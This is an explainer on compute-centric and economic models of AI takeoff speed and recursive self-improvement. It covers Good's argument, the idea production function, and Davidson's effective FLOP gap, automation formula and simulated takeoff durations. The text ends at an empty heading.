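# Compute-centric models of AI takeoff and the economics of recursive self-improvement

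## What do "takeoff speed" and "recursive self-improvement" mean?

Compute-centric models of AI takeoff are mathematical models of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) would advance once AI systems take over some or all of the work of AI research. They treat an AI system's abilities as depending mainly on how much computation ("compute") went into training it and how well the training methods used that computation. Economists also study the question, using the tools they use to explain long-run growth. They treat AI research as an industry that turns researchers and chips into better algorithms, and ask what happens when AI can do the researchers' job. Their answers range from a speed-up that fades to several years of progress in a single year.

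### Good's argument and the step it skips

The idea of recursive self-improvement dates from 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

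Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument works only if the process repeats, with the first machine building a second, the second building a third, and each better than the last at building machines. But Good's passage doesn't explain why the improvements should stay the same size. If each machine builds a successor 10% more capable than itself, then after fifty generations the latest machine is over a hundred times as capable as the original. If instead the easy improvements come first and the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every machine still builds a better one, but the total gain levels off at about 21%.

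In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis" (quoted in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). It holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This is an empirical claim and may be false. Much of the modelling since then amounts to quantifying it.

### Four claims and one phrase

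Good's "unquestionably" covered several claims that later writers have had to separate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four.

The weakest sense of "recursive self-improvement" is feedback, which means only that AI systems help to make the next AI systems. Nearly every technology has some feedback (engineers have long used computers to design computers), and AI has had it for years.

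Full automation of AI research is a much stronger claim. It means that AI could make technical advances at least as good as human researchers', at equal cost and without human help. Cunningham and colleagues define it by what AI is able to do, because a company might keep researchers it no longer needs, whether because of regulation or because it is slow to change.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up even though nobody adds researchers or chips from outside. The term describes how the pace of progress changes, regardless of who does the work. When better algorithms alone drive the acceleration, on a fixed stock of chips, it is called a software intelligence explosion.

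Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" in a strict sense to mean singular growth, in which a curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literal infinity. The serious claim is that such a curve could fit events well for a while, until growth reaches some limit that the model leaves out.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A laboratory could automate all of its research and still see its progress slow down if each discovery makes the next harder to find. Progress could accelerate while people still do part of the work if AI's contribution grows fast enough. A curve can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity on any date.

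Writers have used "recursive self-improvement" for almost all of this. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the economics paper, compared the phrase's meanings in a companion note at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk apply the phrase to any feedback at all. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to produce growth faster than exponential. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, Lambert requires a loop that is closed, amplifies itself and loses no efficiency as it runs. He argues that today's loop fails this test because friction reduces the gains. Cunningham and Whitfill abandoned the phrase as a technical term and instead asked how strong the feedback is.

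"Recursive self-improvement" has been used in different senses even in discussions of a single company. In May 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic saw signs of AI speeding up AI research, and called this recursive self-improvement. In June Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserved the phrase for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and said that no such system exists yet. Clark's newsletter that month, according to Cunningham, allowed for both a "maximalist" version (the autonomous successor) and a "prosaic" one (a compounding speed-up of the laboratories' own productivity). So in the summer of 2026 two careful people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement had begun.

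Terminology in technical papers is just as loose. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 of them in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and complained that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" lump together "fundamentally different ambitions", from a model that revises its own answer to one that conducts AI research. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" to cover every case, including those where humans still do almost everything and those where the gains soon fade. This broad definition is practical because researchers can then try to measure the strength of the effect separately.

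### Takeoff speed

"Takeoff" is the period during which AI goes from useful to transformative, and people have measured its speed in different ways. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an economic definition, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The idea is that a slow takeoff gives the world several years of large but bearable change before much more disruptive change starts.

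In his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, distinguished the takeoff of AI's capabilities from the takeoff of its impact, because either could be faster than the other. Regulation might keep very capable systems out of the economy for decades. Or organisations might adopt advanced AI with less delay than they adopted earlier AI, in which case the impact would arrive over a shorter period than the capabilities did. Davidson thought that impact probably matters more, but it is also harder to forecast. His main measure of capabilities takeoff is the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%.

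Most of the words in that definition have special meanings. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the brain does on the spot, such as a plumber looking at a leak and deciding what to try. Each task is weighted by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. If people earned 80% of that pay from one group of tasks and 20% from another, an AI that could do only the second group could do 20% of cognitive tasks, however many tasks were in the group. "Readily" means that the necessary engineering and reorganisation would pay for itself and would take an organisation less than a year if it made this a priority. AI can "automate" a task if it can perform the task and there are enough chips to run it in place of all the people who do that task. Davidson uses "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can readily perform about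 100% of cognitive tasks.

The definition is precise but hard to apply. Davidson conceded that the start and end points are fairly arbitrary and that there is no straightforward way to measure the percentages. A forecast in these terms is therefore hard to check against events, even years later.

Davidson argued that takeoff speed matters because a fast takeoff leaves less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point where it is too late to act. It also leaves less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not themselves dangerous, and less time for the technology to spread, so power may become more concentrated. Counterintuitively, if the training requirements for AGI stay the same, a faster takeoff means that AGI arrives later, because the weaker systems before it did less to speed up the research.

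Calling a takeoff "slow" can mislead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compared the sort of takeoff Davidson describes to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but the descent is still terrifying.

### Effective compute

The models usually forecast capabilities from effective compute, which is training compute (T) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (A). Training compute is the amount of computation used to train the final model. Algorithmic efficiency, which Davidson calls "software", is higher when a given level of capability requires less computation.

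OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to train a model to the same basic skill at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. If A is 1 in 2019, it is 700 in 2026. A developer who uses as much computation in 2026 as OpenAI used on GPT-2 has 700 times the effective compute, and one who uses ten times as much computation has 7,000 times. In this accounting, a tenfold gain from better algorithms counts the same as a tenfold gain from more chips, so research can substitute for hardware.

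The equivalence is an assumption, and there is evidence against it. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula in which effective compute equals T multiplied by whichever is smaller, A or T. With A at 700 and T at 100, simple multiplication gives 70,000, but the extreme formula gives only 10,000 because the extra efficiency has no effect until someone builds a bigger computer.

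### Elasticity and substitution

In economics, the elasticity of an output with respect to an input is the percentage change in the output when that input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. If a bakery increases its bakers' hours by 1%, keeps the same ovens and gets 0.6% more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to labour is 0.6. When output follows a power law, Y = X^a, the elasticity is the exponent a.

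Elasticities multiply along a chain of effects, which makes them useful for analyzing feedback loops. If 1% more algorithmic efficiency yields 2% more capability, and 1% more capability makes research 0.3% faster, then 1% more efficiency makes research about 0.6% faster.

The bakery's 0.6 will fall as it adds bakers, though. With one oven, a second baker helps a lot, but a tenth adds little. How quickly the number falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. (Formally, it is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm shifts the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%.) Rye flour can replace some wheat flour, but bakers cannot replace ovens, so the elasticity between bakers and ovens is close to zero. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling on output, however plentiful the other becomes.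 In the growth model that Davidson used, even an infinite supply of thinking would raise world output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of buildings and machines stayed fixed.

AI research needs chips for two purposes. Researchers use them to test ideas (experimental compute), and AI systems that do research also need them to run (inference compute). If thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, even a million AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for chips to run experiments on.

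### The idea production function

The last piece of equipment is an equation for research itself. The economist Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe technological progress in general, and modellers of AI have borrowed it with A as algorithmic efficiency:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which A improves. L is research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for people duplicating effort when they work at the same time. With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice the progress. The exponent β represents what Ord calls the fishing-out effect. When β is positive, ideas get harder to find as the stock of them grows.

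Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If L is constant, the growth rate varies only with A^(−β). When β is positive, this term shrinks as A grows, so the growth rate falls. Each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before. With β = 1, successive doublings might take one, two, four and eight years; with β = 0.5, each takes about 41% longer than the last. This algebra supplies the step missing from Good's argument by showing that a fixed team keeps making progress but cannot sustain even exponential growth, let alone an explosion.

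Technology has nonetheless grown more or less exponentially for a long time, which Jones attributed to growth in the number of researchers. If the number of researchers, L, grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of technology, A, settles at (λ/β) × n. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r = 0.5 and the research workforce doubles every two years, algorithmic efficiency doubles every four years.

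There is good evidence that β is positive. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Bloom and others showing that ideas are getting harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same. With AI, L depends on A, because better algorithms supply more research labour. The dispute over acceleration is largely about whether that extra labour outweighs the effect of β.

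### From Good to the models of 2026

Good wrote no equations, but Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999 did. In their equations, AI labour speeds up the improvement of computers. Ord describes this early work as little known. Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the phrase "recursive self-improvement" into use, and in 2013 he also called for an economics of the subject whose central quantity would be "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

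A separate line of work, based on computation, began in 2020 with a report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, known as Bio Anchors. She used comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when someone could afford it. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) kept her assumption that capabilities rise continuously with training compute, but examined how quickly AI would approach that level. Its simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, lets AI do part of the research along the way.

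Cunningham and colleagues name Davidson's framework and an earlier paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones as the foundations of the economics of recursive self-improvement. The 2025 papers mostly studied one part of the problem at a time. Daniel Eth and Davidson asked whether better software could sustain an acceleration by itself, and Whitfill and Cheryl Wu asked whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stop it. In 2026 Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek combined these parts in a network model, in which advances in one field of research speed up others and growing output pays for more of everything.

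## How does Davidson's framework calculate takeoff speed?

Davidson calculates the length of takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the world's largest training run. If the distance is four orders of magnitude and the speed averages half an order of magnitude a year, takeoff lasts eight years. The calculation is difficult because nobody knows the distance and because AI itself raises the speed during takeoff.

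### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson calls the distance the effective FLOP gap. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single step of computer arithmetic. A run of 10^30 effective FLOP is worth as much as 10^30 ordinary FLOP used with 2020 algorithms. Neither the AI at the start of the gap nor the AI at its end existed when he wrote, so he collected indirect evidence, much of it weak by his own account, and looked for a gap size that didn't conflict too badly with any of it.

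Some of the evidence only sets an upper limit on the gap. Davidson's median guess was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 FLOP, ten times the Bio Anchors figure for transformative AI because AGI is a higher bar. The largest public training run by mid-2022, for Google's language model PaLM, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the gap had to be under 12 orders of magnitude. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, Davidson also judged that a 300-fold scale-up of the best systems, to about 10^27 FLOP, wouldn't enable AI to do 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to 9 orders of magnitude.

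The *Takeoff speeds report* has a rough check on this judgement. About half of the world's annual output of $100 trillion goes to labour, so AI that could do 1% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $500 billion a year. The value of AI was doubling about every two years, while training runs grew about tenfold in the same time. Getting from 1% to 20% takes a little over four doublings, and so a little over four orders of magnitude more compute. Even if the systems of 2022 could already do 1% of tasks, which Davidson doubted, AI wouldn't reach 20% until training runs passed 3 × 10^28 FLOP, which would put the ceiling at about 7.5.

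Davidson based his estimate of the gap on how much AI improves when it gets more compute. GPT-3 used about 100 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he credited better algorithms with another factor of three, so the two models are about 2.5 orders of magnitude apart. His impression from using both was that an AI able to do 20% of language tasks would need two more jumps of that size, or about 5 orders of magnitude, to do all of them. He later lowered this to 4, because developers had since learned to get more improvement out of each extra FLOP. He acknowledged that people may be bad at noticing differences between systems much less intelligent than themselves, which would make his impression unreliable.

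Davidson also arrived at about 5 orders of magnitude using benchmarks. The researcher Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated the scores of GPT models on a range of tests, and he projected that models would pass 90% on the first test about 4 orders of magnitude before the last. Davidson subtracted 1 for more efficient scaling and added 2 because paid work is more varied than language tests that researchers chose for being suitably hard. In the board game Go, 1 to 3 orders of magnitude covered the range from intermediate amateur to the best player in the world, but Go is only one task.

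Studies of brain volume and IQ suggest a much smaller gap. From them, Davidson estimated that a 10% bigger brain brings about 4.5 extra IQ points. Making a brain ten times bigger takes 24 such increases, which would add about 110 points, the difference between an IQ of 45 and one of 155. He thought that was enough to go from being able to do under 20% of tasks to all of them. If AI models scale like brains, a model ten times larger would cross the whole gap. A larger model also needs proportionally more data, so training it takes about 100 times the compute, or 2 orders of magnitude. The gap is only 1 order of magnitude if training compute scales like the computation a brain does while growing up, since people with bigger brains don't get extra years of experience to learn from.

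This extrapolation goes far beyond any human brain. It also doesn't account for the likelihood that AI will be very good at some tasks long before it can do others, just as a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers that someone with an IQ of 45 can't multiply in their head. AI may therefore reach 20% of tasks early and take much longer over the rest, so Davidson read the brain evidence as a low estimate.

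The difficulty of automating only part of a job also suggests a small gap. An AI might be able to write a presentation, but only from a plan in a special format. Someone still has to produce the plan, and doing the whole thing by hand may be easier. Davidson imagined 100 basic tasks, with each job requiring 90 of them, and supposed that a firm can't automate any of a job until AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks. If AI masters the tasks one by one in random order, firms can automate little for a long time. Then nearly every job becomes partly automatable at about the same point, and fully automatable soon afterwards. His definition of "readily" strengthens this effect because it gives firms only a year to rearrange their work.

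Task horizon, by contrast, is a reason to expect a wider gap. In Bio Anchors, the horizon is how much a model has to process before anyone can tell whether a change to the model has helped. Ten seconds might be enough for a short piece of text, while a long project might need a month. Training compute rises in proportion to the horizon, and a month contains about 260,000 ten-second intervals. So if short-horizon training is enough for 20% of tasks but the hardest tasks need a month, the gap is more than 5 orders of magnitude. Davidson gave this argument little weight because he wasn't sure that the concept of task horizon was useful.

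Davidson's best guess for the gap was 4 orders of magnitude, and he thought anything from about 1 to 8 plausible. A gap below 2 seemed at odds with how modestly language models improved with each tenfold increase in compute, and a gap much above 5 seemed at odds with how much brain size appears to matter. His estimate also depends on how much compute it takes to train AGI. It falls to 2 or 3 if AGI needs only 10^30 FLOP, which leaves less room for a gap, and rises to 5 or 6 if AGI needs 10^38 or more. The central estimate is a compromise between evidence from machine learning and evidence from brains, which differ by about 3 orders of magnitude. This difference matters a good deal because, at the speeds he estimated without automation, each order of magnitude takes more than two years.

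### The speed without automation

The effective compute in the largest training run is a product:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Davidson's growth rates are continuously compounded, so when quantities multiply, their growth rates add. A rate of 100% means growth by a factor of 2.7 in a year, and dividing any rate by 2.3 converts it to orders of magnitude per year.

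Davidson expected investment to speed up at a point he calls "wake-up", when governments, investors and large companies realize how valuable AI could be. He thought systems short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, while the world was investing only tens of billions in AI. His best guess was that wake-up comes when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, though a footnote in the same Open Philanthropy summary gives 3%. Either way, investment is already growing rapidly by the time AI can automate 20% of those tasks.

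For algorithmic efficiency, Davidson estimated the returns to research, r, from past data. OpenAI found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model, halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020, which is an efficiency growth rate of 52% a year. Tamay Besiroglu's dissertation, which used the number of people publishing papers as a proxy, implied that spending on computer vision research grew by about 20% a year. Dividing 52 by 20 gives an r of about 2.5.

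Davidson then halved it. Researchers get quick feedback on an image benchmark, and he followed Bio Anchors in supposing that they would be worse at saving computation on something nobody had built before. Hence his figure of 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research spending. After wake-up he had cumulative spending grow by 25% a year, so algorithmic efficiency grows by 1.25 × 25%, or about 31%, and doubles every 2.2 years. The data were poor enough that he let r range from 0.8 to 5 in his simulations. (The correction for the benchmark is as big as the whole of the final estimate.)

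The hardware data were better. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, the FLOP per dollar of graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, grew by 28% a year between 2006 and 2022, while cumulative spending on semiconductor research grew by 5.4% a year. FLOP per dollar therefore doubled 5.2 times for each doubling of cumulative spending, compared with about 7 times between 1970 and 2008.

Davidson guessed that annual spending on hardware research would grow by 17% a year after wake-up. American defence research grew by 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and Nvidia's research budget by 19% a year from 2016 to 2021. Each doubling of cumulative research spending doubles FLOP per dollar 5.2 times, so 17% growth should eventually make FLOP per dollar grow by 88% a year. But cumulative spending responds slowly to growth in the annual budget. If the world has spent $100 on chip research so far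 and spends $5 this year, the total grows by 5%. If the budget rises by 17% to $5.85 next year, the total grows by only 5.6%. At this pace, growth in the total takes about eight years to pass 10%. FLOP per dollar therefore keeps doubling only about every three years at first, and speeds up later.

Davidson splits the last factor, dollars, into the world's spending on AI chips and the share of those chips used in the largest run. To estimate how fast total spending could grow, he asked how quickly manufacturers could expand production if funding were unlimited. He looked at the revenues of the chipmaker TSMC, munitions output in the Second World War and the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory, and settled on growth of about 22% a year.

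The share can grow much faster, since a developer can buy a larger part of existing production. Davidson guessed that it would triple every year until it reached a cap of about a tenth of the world's computation. That might mean 30% of the world's suitable chips working on one run for four months. In 2022 the share had room to grow by 3 or 4 orders of magnitude, but he expected developers to have used up much of that by 2030, leaving 1 or 2.

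| What grows after wake-up | Growth rate | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 31% | 0.13 |
| FLOP per dollar | about 23%, then rising | 0.10, then rising |
| World spending on AI chips | 22% | 0.10 |
| Share of chips in the largest run | 72%, until the cap | 0.31 |

Davidson gives two growth rates for the input in the last row. The 72% shown there means roughly a doubling every year, but he also describes the input as tripling every year, which would be 110%, or 0.48 orders of magnitude a year. The difference matters little here because the share can grow by only about one more order of magnitude, which takes two or three years at either rate.

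Davidson put total growth at about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share is rising, and about 0.4 afterwards. In the toy case, the gap is 4 orders of magnitude. The rising share supplies 1 of these while the other three factors are also growing, so it adds no time. Those factors must supply the remaining 3, which takes 7.5 years at 0.4 a year, and Davidson rounds this to 8. If the gap were only 2, they would have to supply 1, which would take two or three years. A smaller gap therefore takes disproportionately less time to cross.

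This is how fast takeoff would be if, as Davidson describes it, people only used AI for demonstrations. It includes the effect of the money that impressive AI attracts, but not the effect of any work the AI does.

### One step of the Full Takeoff Model

A research institute coded the Full Takeoff Model simulation and ran it for Davidson. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where anyone can change the inputs. The simulation advances in small time steps, and the calculations within each step are fairly simple.

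At the start of takeoff in Davidson's best-guess scenario, the largest training run uses 10^32 FLOP of effective compute, which the program calculates by multiplying algorithmic efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent. The program then converts effective compute into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. Davidson set 10^32 FLOP equal to 20% of tasks and 10^36 equal to 100%, which reproduces the gap of 4 orders of magnitude, and he filled in the other values by a method he calls "pretty hacky". If the remaining tasks were spread evenly across the gap, each tenfold increase in effective compute would let AI perform another 20% of tasks, so a run of 10^33 FLOP would produce AI that can do 40%.

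The program also checks that there are enough chips to automate these tasks, though a lack of chips is rarely an obstacle. Training a model takes so much computation that the same hardware can run an enormous number of copies afterwards. By Davidson's best guesses, the world could run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time anyone trained the first.

This abundance might also make up for a smaller training run. Running a model for longer on each problem, or generating many answers and picking the best, can improve results as much as making the model larger. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing among them helped as much as using a model 30 times the size. Davidson thought this could lower the training compute required for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, and his takeoff model has a setting for it.

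The program then calculates how much research gets done. People and equipment grow as in the toy case, and AI takes over the tasks it can do. The two effects multiply, so if investment has doubled the inputs to hardware research and automation doubles them again, the total is four times as large. Davidson assumed that research takes somewhat less training compute to automate than other work, so when AI can do 20% of tasks in the economy, it might already do 40% of those in AI and chip research. After wake-up, the share of the world's compute that runs AI researchers also rises quickly, to a cap of about 20% for software research.

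The program adds this research to the cumulative total and converts it into better algorithms and better chips, using the returns of 1.25 for algorithms and 5.2 for chips. These returns fall as algorithms and chips approach their physical limits. Better algorithms immediately make every chip in the world more useful, but better chip designs improve only new chips, so the program tracks both the stock of chips and each year's production.

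Automation also raises world output, which increases the money available for training. Without AI, output grows by about 3% a year. If AI raises that to 7%, spending on the largest training run grows 4 percentage points faster. The next step begins with better algorithms, better chips and more money. These allow a larger training run, so AI can do a few more tasks than before.

### The automation formula

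How much more work gets done when AI takes over some of the tasks? Suppose it takes over half. The people who did those tasks move to the other half, where there are now twice as many workers for each task. If AI at least keeps pace on its own half, output doubles. In general, when AI automates a share x of tasks, output rises by at least

1/(1−x)

because the same number of people are now working on only 1−x of the tasks.

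AI can soon do more than keep pace, since developers can run far more copies than there were workers. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Davidson used a standard formula from economics in which total output is an average of the output of all the tasks, but an average that gives extra weight to whichever tasks are furthest behind:

Y = [average of y^ρ over all tasks]^(1/ρ)

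Here y is the output of a single task and Y is total output. The parameter ρ (rho) sets the strength of the bottleneck. Davidson's best guess was −0.5, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds. With unlimited AI, the automated tasks add nothing to the average, because a huge number raised to a negative power is almost zero. The remaining tasks then set the limit:

Y = 1/(1−x)^(1−1/ρ) = 1/(1−x)^3

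One of the three powers comes from people moving to the tasks that have not been automated. The other two come from the abundance of AI on the automated tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The largest increases need a very large amount of AI. Suppose half the tasks are automated. If AI produces five times as much on each of its tasks as people do on each of theirs, the formula gives a 3.8-fold increase. If AI produces fifty times as much, the increase is only 6.1-fold. Beyond that, extra copies of the AI do little, and most further gains have to come from automating more tasks.

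Davidson applied the formula both to economic output and to the amount of research done in a year. For research, the formula gives the immediate increase in the pace of progress. The simulation also accounts for how some of this gain disappears as faster progress uses up the easier ideas. Davidson based his value for ρ on evidence he called only weakly relevant, and the largest possible gains depend heavily on that value. If ρ were −1, the exponent would be 2, and automating 75% of tasks could raise output at most 16 times instead of 64.

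For a rough idea of when AI begins to matter more than investment, the *Takeoff speeds report* uses a simpler equation without this bottleneck:

research input = L^(1−x) × C^x

L is human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and x is the share of tasks AI can do. At a given level of automation, research input grows at (1−x) times the growth rate of L plus x times the growth rate of C. If effective compute grows by 100% a year, AI adds 100% × x, which overtakes the 25% growth from human investment in software when AI can do a quarter of the tasks. The threshold is about the same for hardware research but about 45% for world spending on chips, because physical capital plays a larger part in the economy as a whole. Bottlenecks would raise all of these thresholds somewhat.

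In Davidson's simulations, automation made the crossing about 2.5 times as fast. A short calculation gives the same number. Let z be the share of the gap still to cross, and suppose that research speeds up by 1/z, as in the smallest-increase formula when tasks are spread evenly. If 20% of tasks are already automated, z starts at 0.8. At a constant speed of 1, the crossing takes 0.8 units of time. At speed 1/z, it takes 0.8²/2, or 0.32, which is 2.5 times as fast. The agreement is partly luck, because the simulation includes much that this calculation omits, but the calculation does show that most of the speedup comes near the end, when AI is doing nearly all the research and the last few tasks are automated very quickly.

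### Limits from capital and experiments

Taken literally, the formula would let output grow without limit as x approaches 100%. Davidson prevented this by reserving a fixed share of tasks for physical capital (machines and equipment). Neither people nor AI can do these tasks, no matter how many AI copies are running.

This leads to the fourfold ceiling on world output in Davidson's longer report, which he put at about sixfold in the Open Philanthropy summary. The formula gives four if capital does half of the tasks and ρ is again −0.5, since (1/0.5)^2 = 4. The exponent is 2 this time because workers do not move from the other tasks to the reserved ones. Davidson allowed a rise of about a hundredfold in hardware research, which depends less on equipment. He described both limits as a "wild guess". They are also temporary, because new machines and better technology raise them.

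In software research, experimental compute takes the place of capital, and Davidson assigned it a fixed share of research tasks. He measured it in physical FLOP, so better algorithms increase the number of AI researchers in the model but not the compute available for their experiments. How much this limits progress has become one of the main disputes about whether software alone could sustain an acceleration.

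## What did Davidson's model predict?

Davidson's median forecast in 2023 was that AI would need about three years to go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks to readily automating all of them. He built the estimate in stages, revising it from 8 years to 12, then to 5 and finally to 3.

### From eight years to three

The 8 years come from the toy calculation, in which people do all the research and cross a gap of 4 orders of magnitude at about half an order of magnitude a year. The Full Takeoff Model, still without automation, gives about 12 years, according to Open Philanthropy's summary. Davidson attributes the increase to bottlenecks and complications that the toy calculation ignored, but he doesn't say how much each one adds. In the full model, for example, large research efforts lose some output to duplicated work, and better chip designs take time to replace the existing stock.

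Automation then cuts the 12 years to about 5, which is the biggest change in the sequence.

The 5-year figure uses a single best guess for every input. To see how much the uncertainty mattered, Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random. Davidson had given each input a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half the draws fell between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. For the compute needed to train AGI, Davidson instead took the distribution from Bio Anchors and raised it by one order of magnitude. He also linked some inputs, so simulations with fast growth in software spending usually had fast growth in hardware spending too.

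Some randomly drawn inputs contradict what people already knew about AI. Suppose a draw puts AGI at 10^30 FLOP and the gap at 6 orders of magnitude. AI that can do 20% of tasks would then need only 10^24 FLOP, less than Google had already used to train PaLM. The program redrew any inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This removed many of the large gaps and lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3, which shortened the median takeoff to about 4 years.

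The last year comes from the possibility that AI and chip research is much easier to automate than other work. In simulations where this is true, AI already does much of the research when takeoff begins.

### The range of outcomes

The table gives the length of takeoff in years. "Research" means the cognitive tasks in AI software and hardware research. The last two columns give Davidson's own beliefs after he adjusted the results for what the model omits.

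| Percentile | Simulations, whole economy | Simulations, research | Davidson, whole economy | Davidson, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 | 5 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 | 25 |

The simulated figures exclude runs in which AI doesn't reach full automation by 2100, which make up at least a tenth of all runs. AGI is very hard to train in most of the excluded runs, so the table probably understates the chance of a long takeoff.

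Takeoff is slower for research than for the whole economy, even though AI might automate research first, because the research measurement starts earlier and includes slow years that the economy-wide one misses. It starts when AI can do only 20% of research tasks and has sped up progress much less. By the time AI can do 20% of tasks in the whole economy, it may already do most research tasks, and progress is already fast.

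Davidson added about 10 percentage points to the model's probability of a takeoff under one year, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden jump, which the model rules out. Otherwise he made takeoff about 30% longer, because organisations take time to put AI to work and to move people to new tasks, and because developers have to do laborious work such as gathering data. The median takeoff time hardly changes, but both tails of the distribution get longer. He did not account for an unusually large effort to slow AI development out of fear of catastrophe.

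Davidson put the probability of a substantial jump around the human level at only about 6%, defining such a jump as more than ten years of progress, at the previous rate, arriving all at once. The *Takeoff speeds report* bases this rough estimate on work by the research group AI Impacts, which had found such jumps in 20 of the 38 technological trends it examined, or about half. Davidson divided this by four because the group had gone looking for jumps, and by four again because AGI is so broad and recent AI progress had been smooth. That left about 3%, which he doubled after hearing an argument from the researcher Nate Soares about how abruptly humans had pulled ahead of chimpanzees.

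### The last ten years before full automation

The Open Philanthropy summary also gives median doubling times, in years, at several points before AI can readily automate everything. These show when the acceleration happens, which the length of takeoff alone does not.

| What doubles | 10 years before | 5 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
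| FLOP per dollar | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| World output | 21.1 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

In the model, progress in algorithms and chips speeds up only modestly until about five years before the end. A year before the end, algorithmic efficiency doubles every two or three months. Davidson thought the predicted growth in world output was unrealistically fast, because the economy in the model adopts new AI without delay.

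### Why easier AGI means a faster takeoff

If AGI takes less compute to train, there is less room for a gap below it. Developers would also cross the gap faster, because they would start while the largest training run still used a small share of the world's chips, and that share could grow quickly. A small gap combined with plenty of unused chips is one of the main ways the simulations produce a takeoff of less than a year.

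Some people considered Davidson's median requirement of 10^36 FLOP high, so he repeated the analysis with a median of about 10^31. The median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the 90th percentile from 12.5 to 6.1. The median for research fell less, from 4.3 years to 3.7. In his post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson wrote that with this lower requirement he would put about 40% on a takeoff of less than a year, compared with about 25% on his own assumptions. He found it hard to make the model produce a takeoff longer than ten years unless AGI needed at least 10^38 FLOP.

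These results compare worlds where AGI is easy with worlds where it is hard. If the difficulty of AGI is fixed, a shorter takeoff makes AGI arrive later. When Davidson tried this in the model, shortening takeoff by two years delayed full automation by three years.

### When would AGI arrive?

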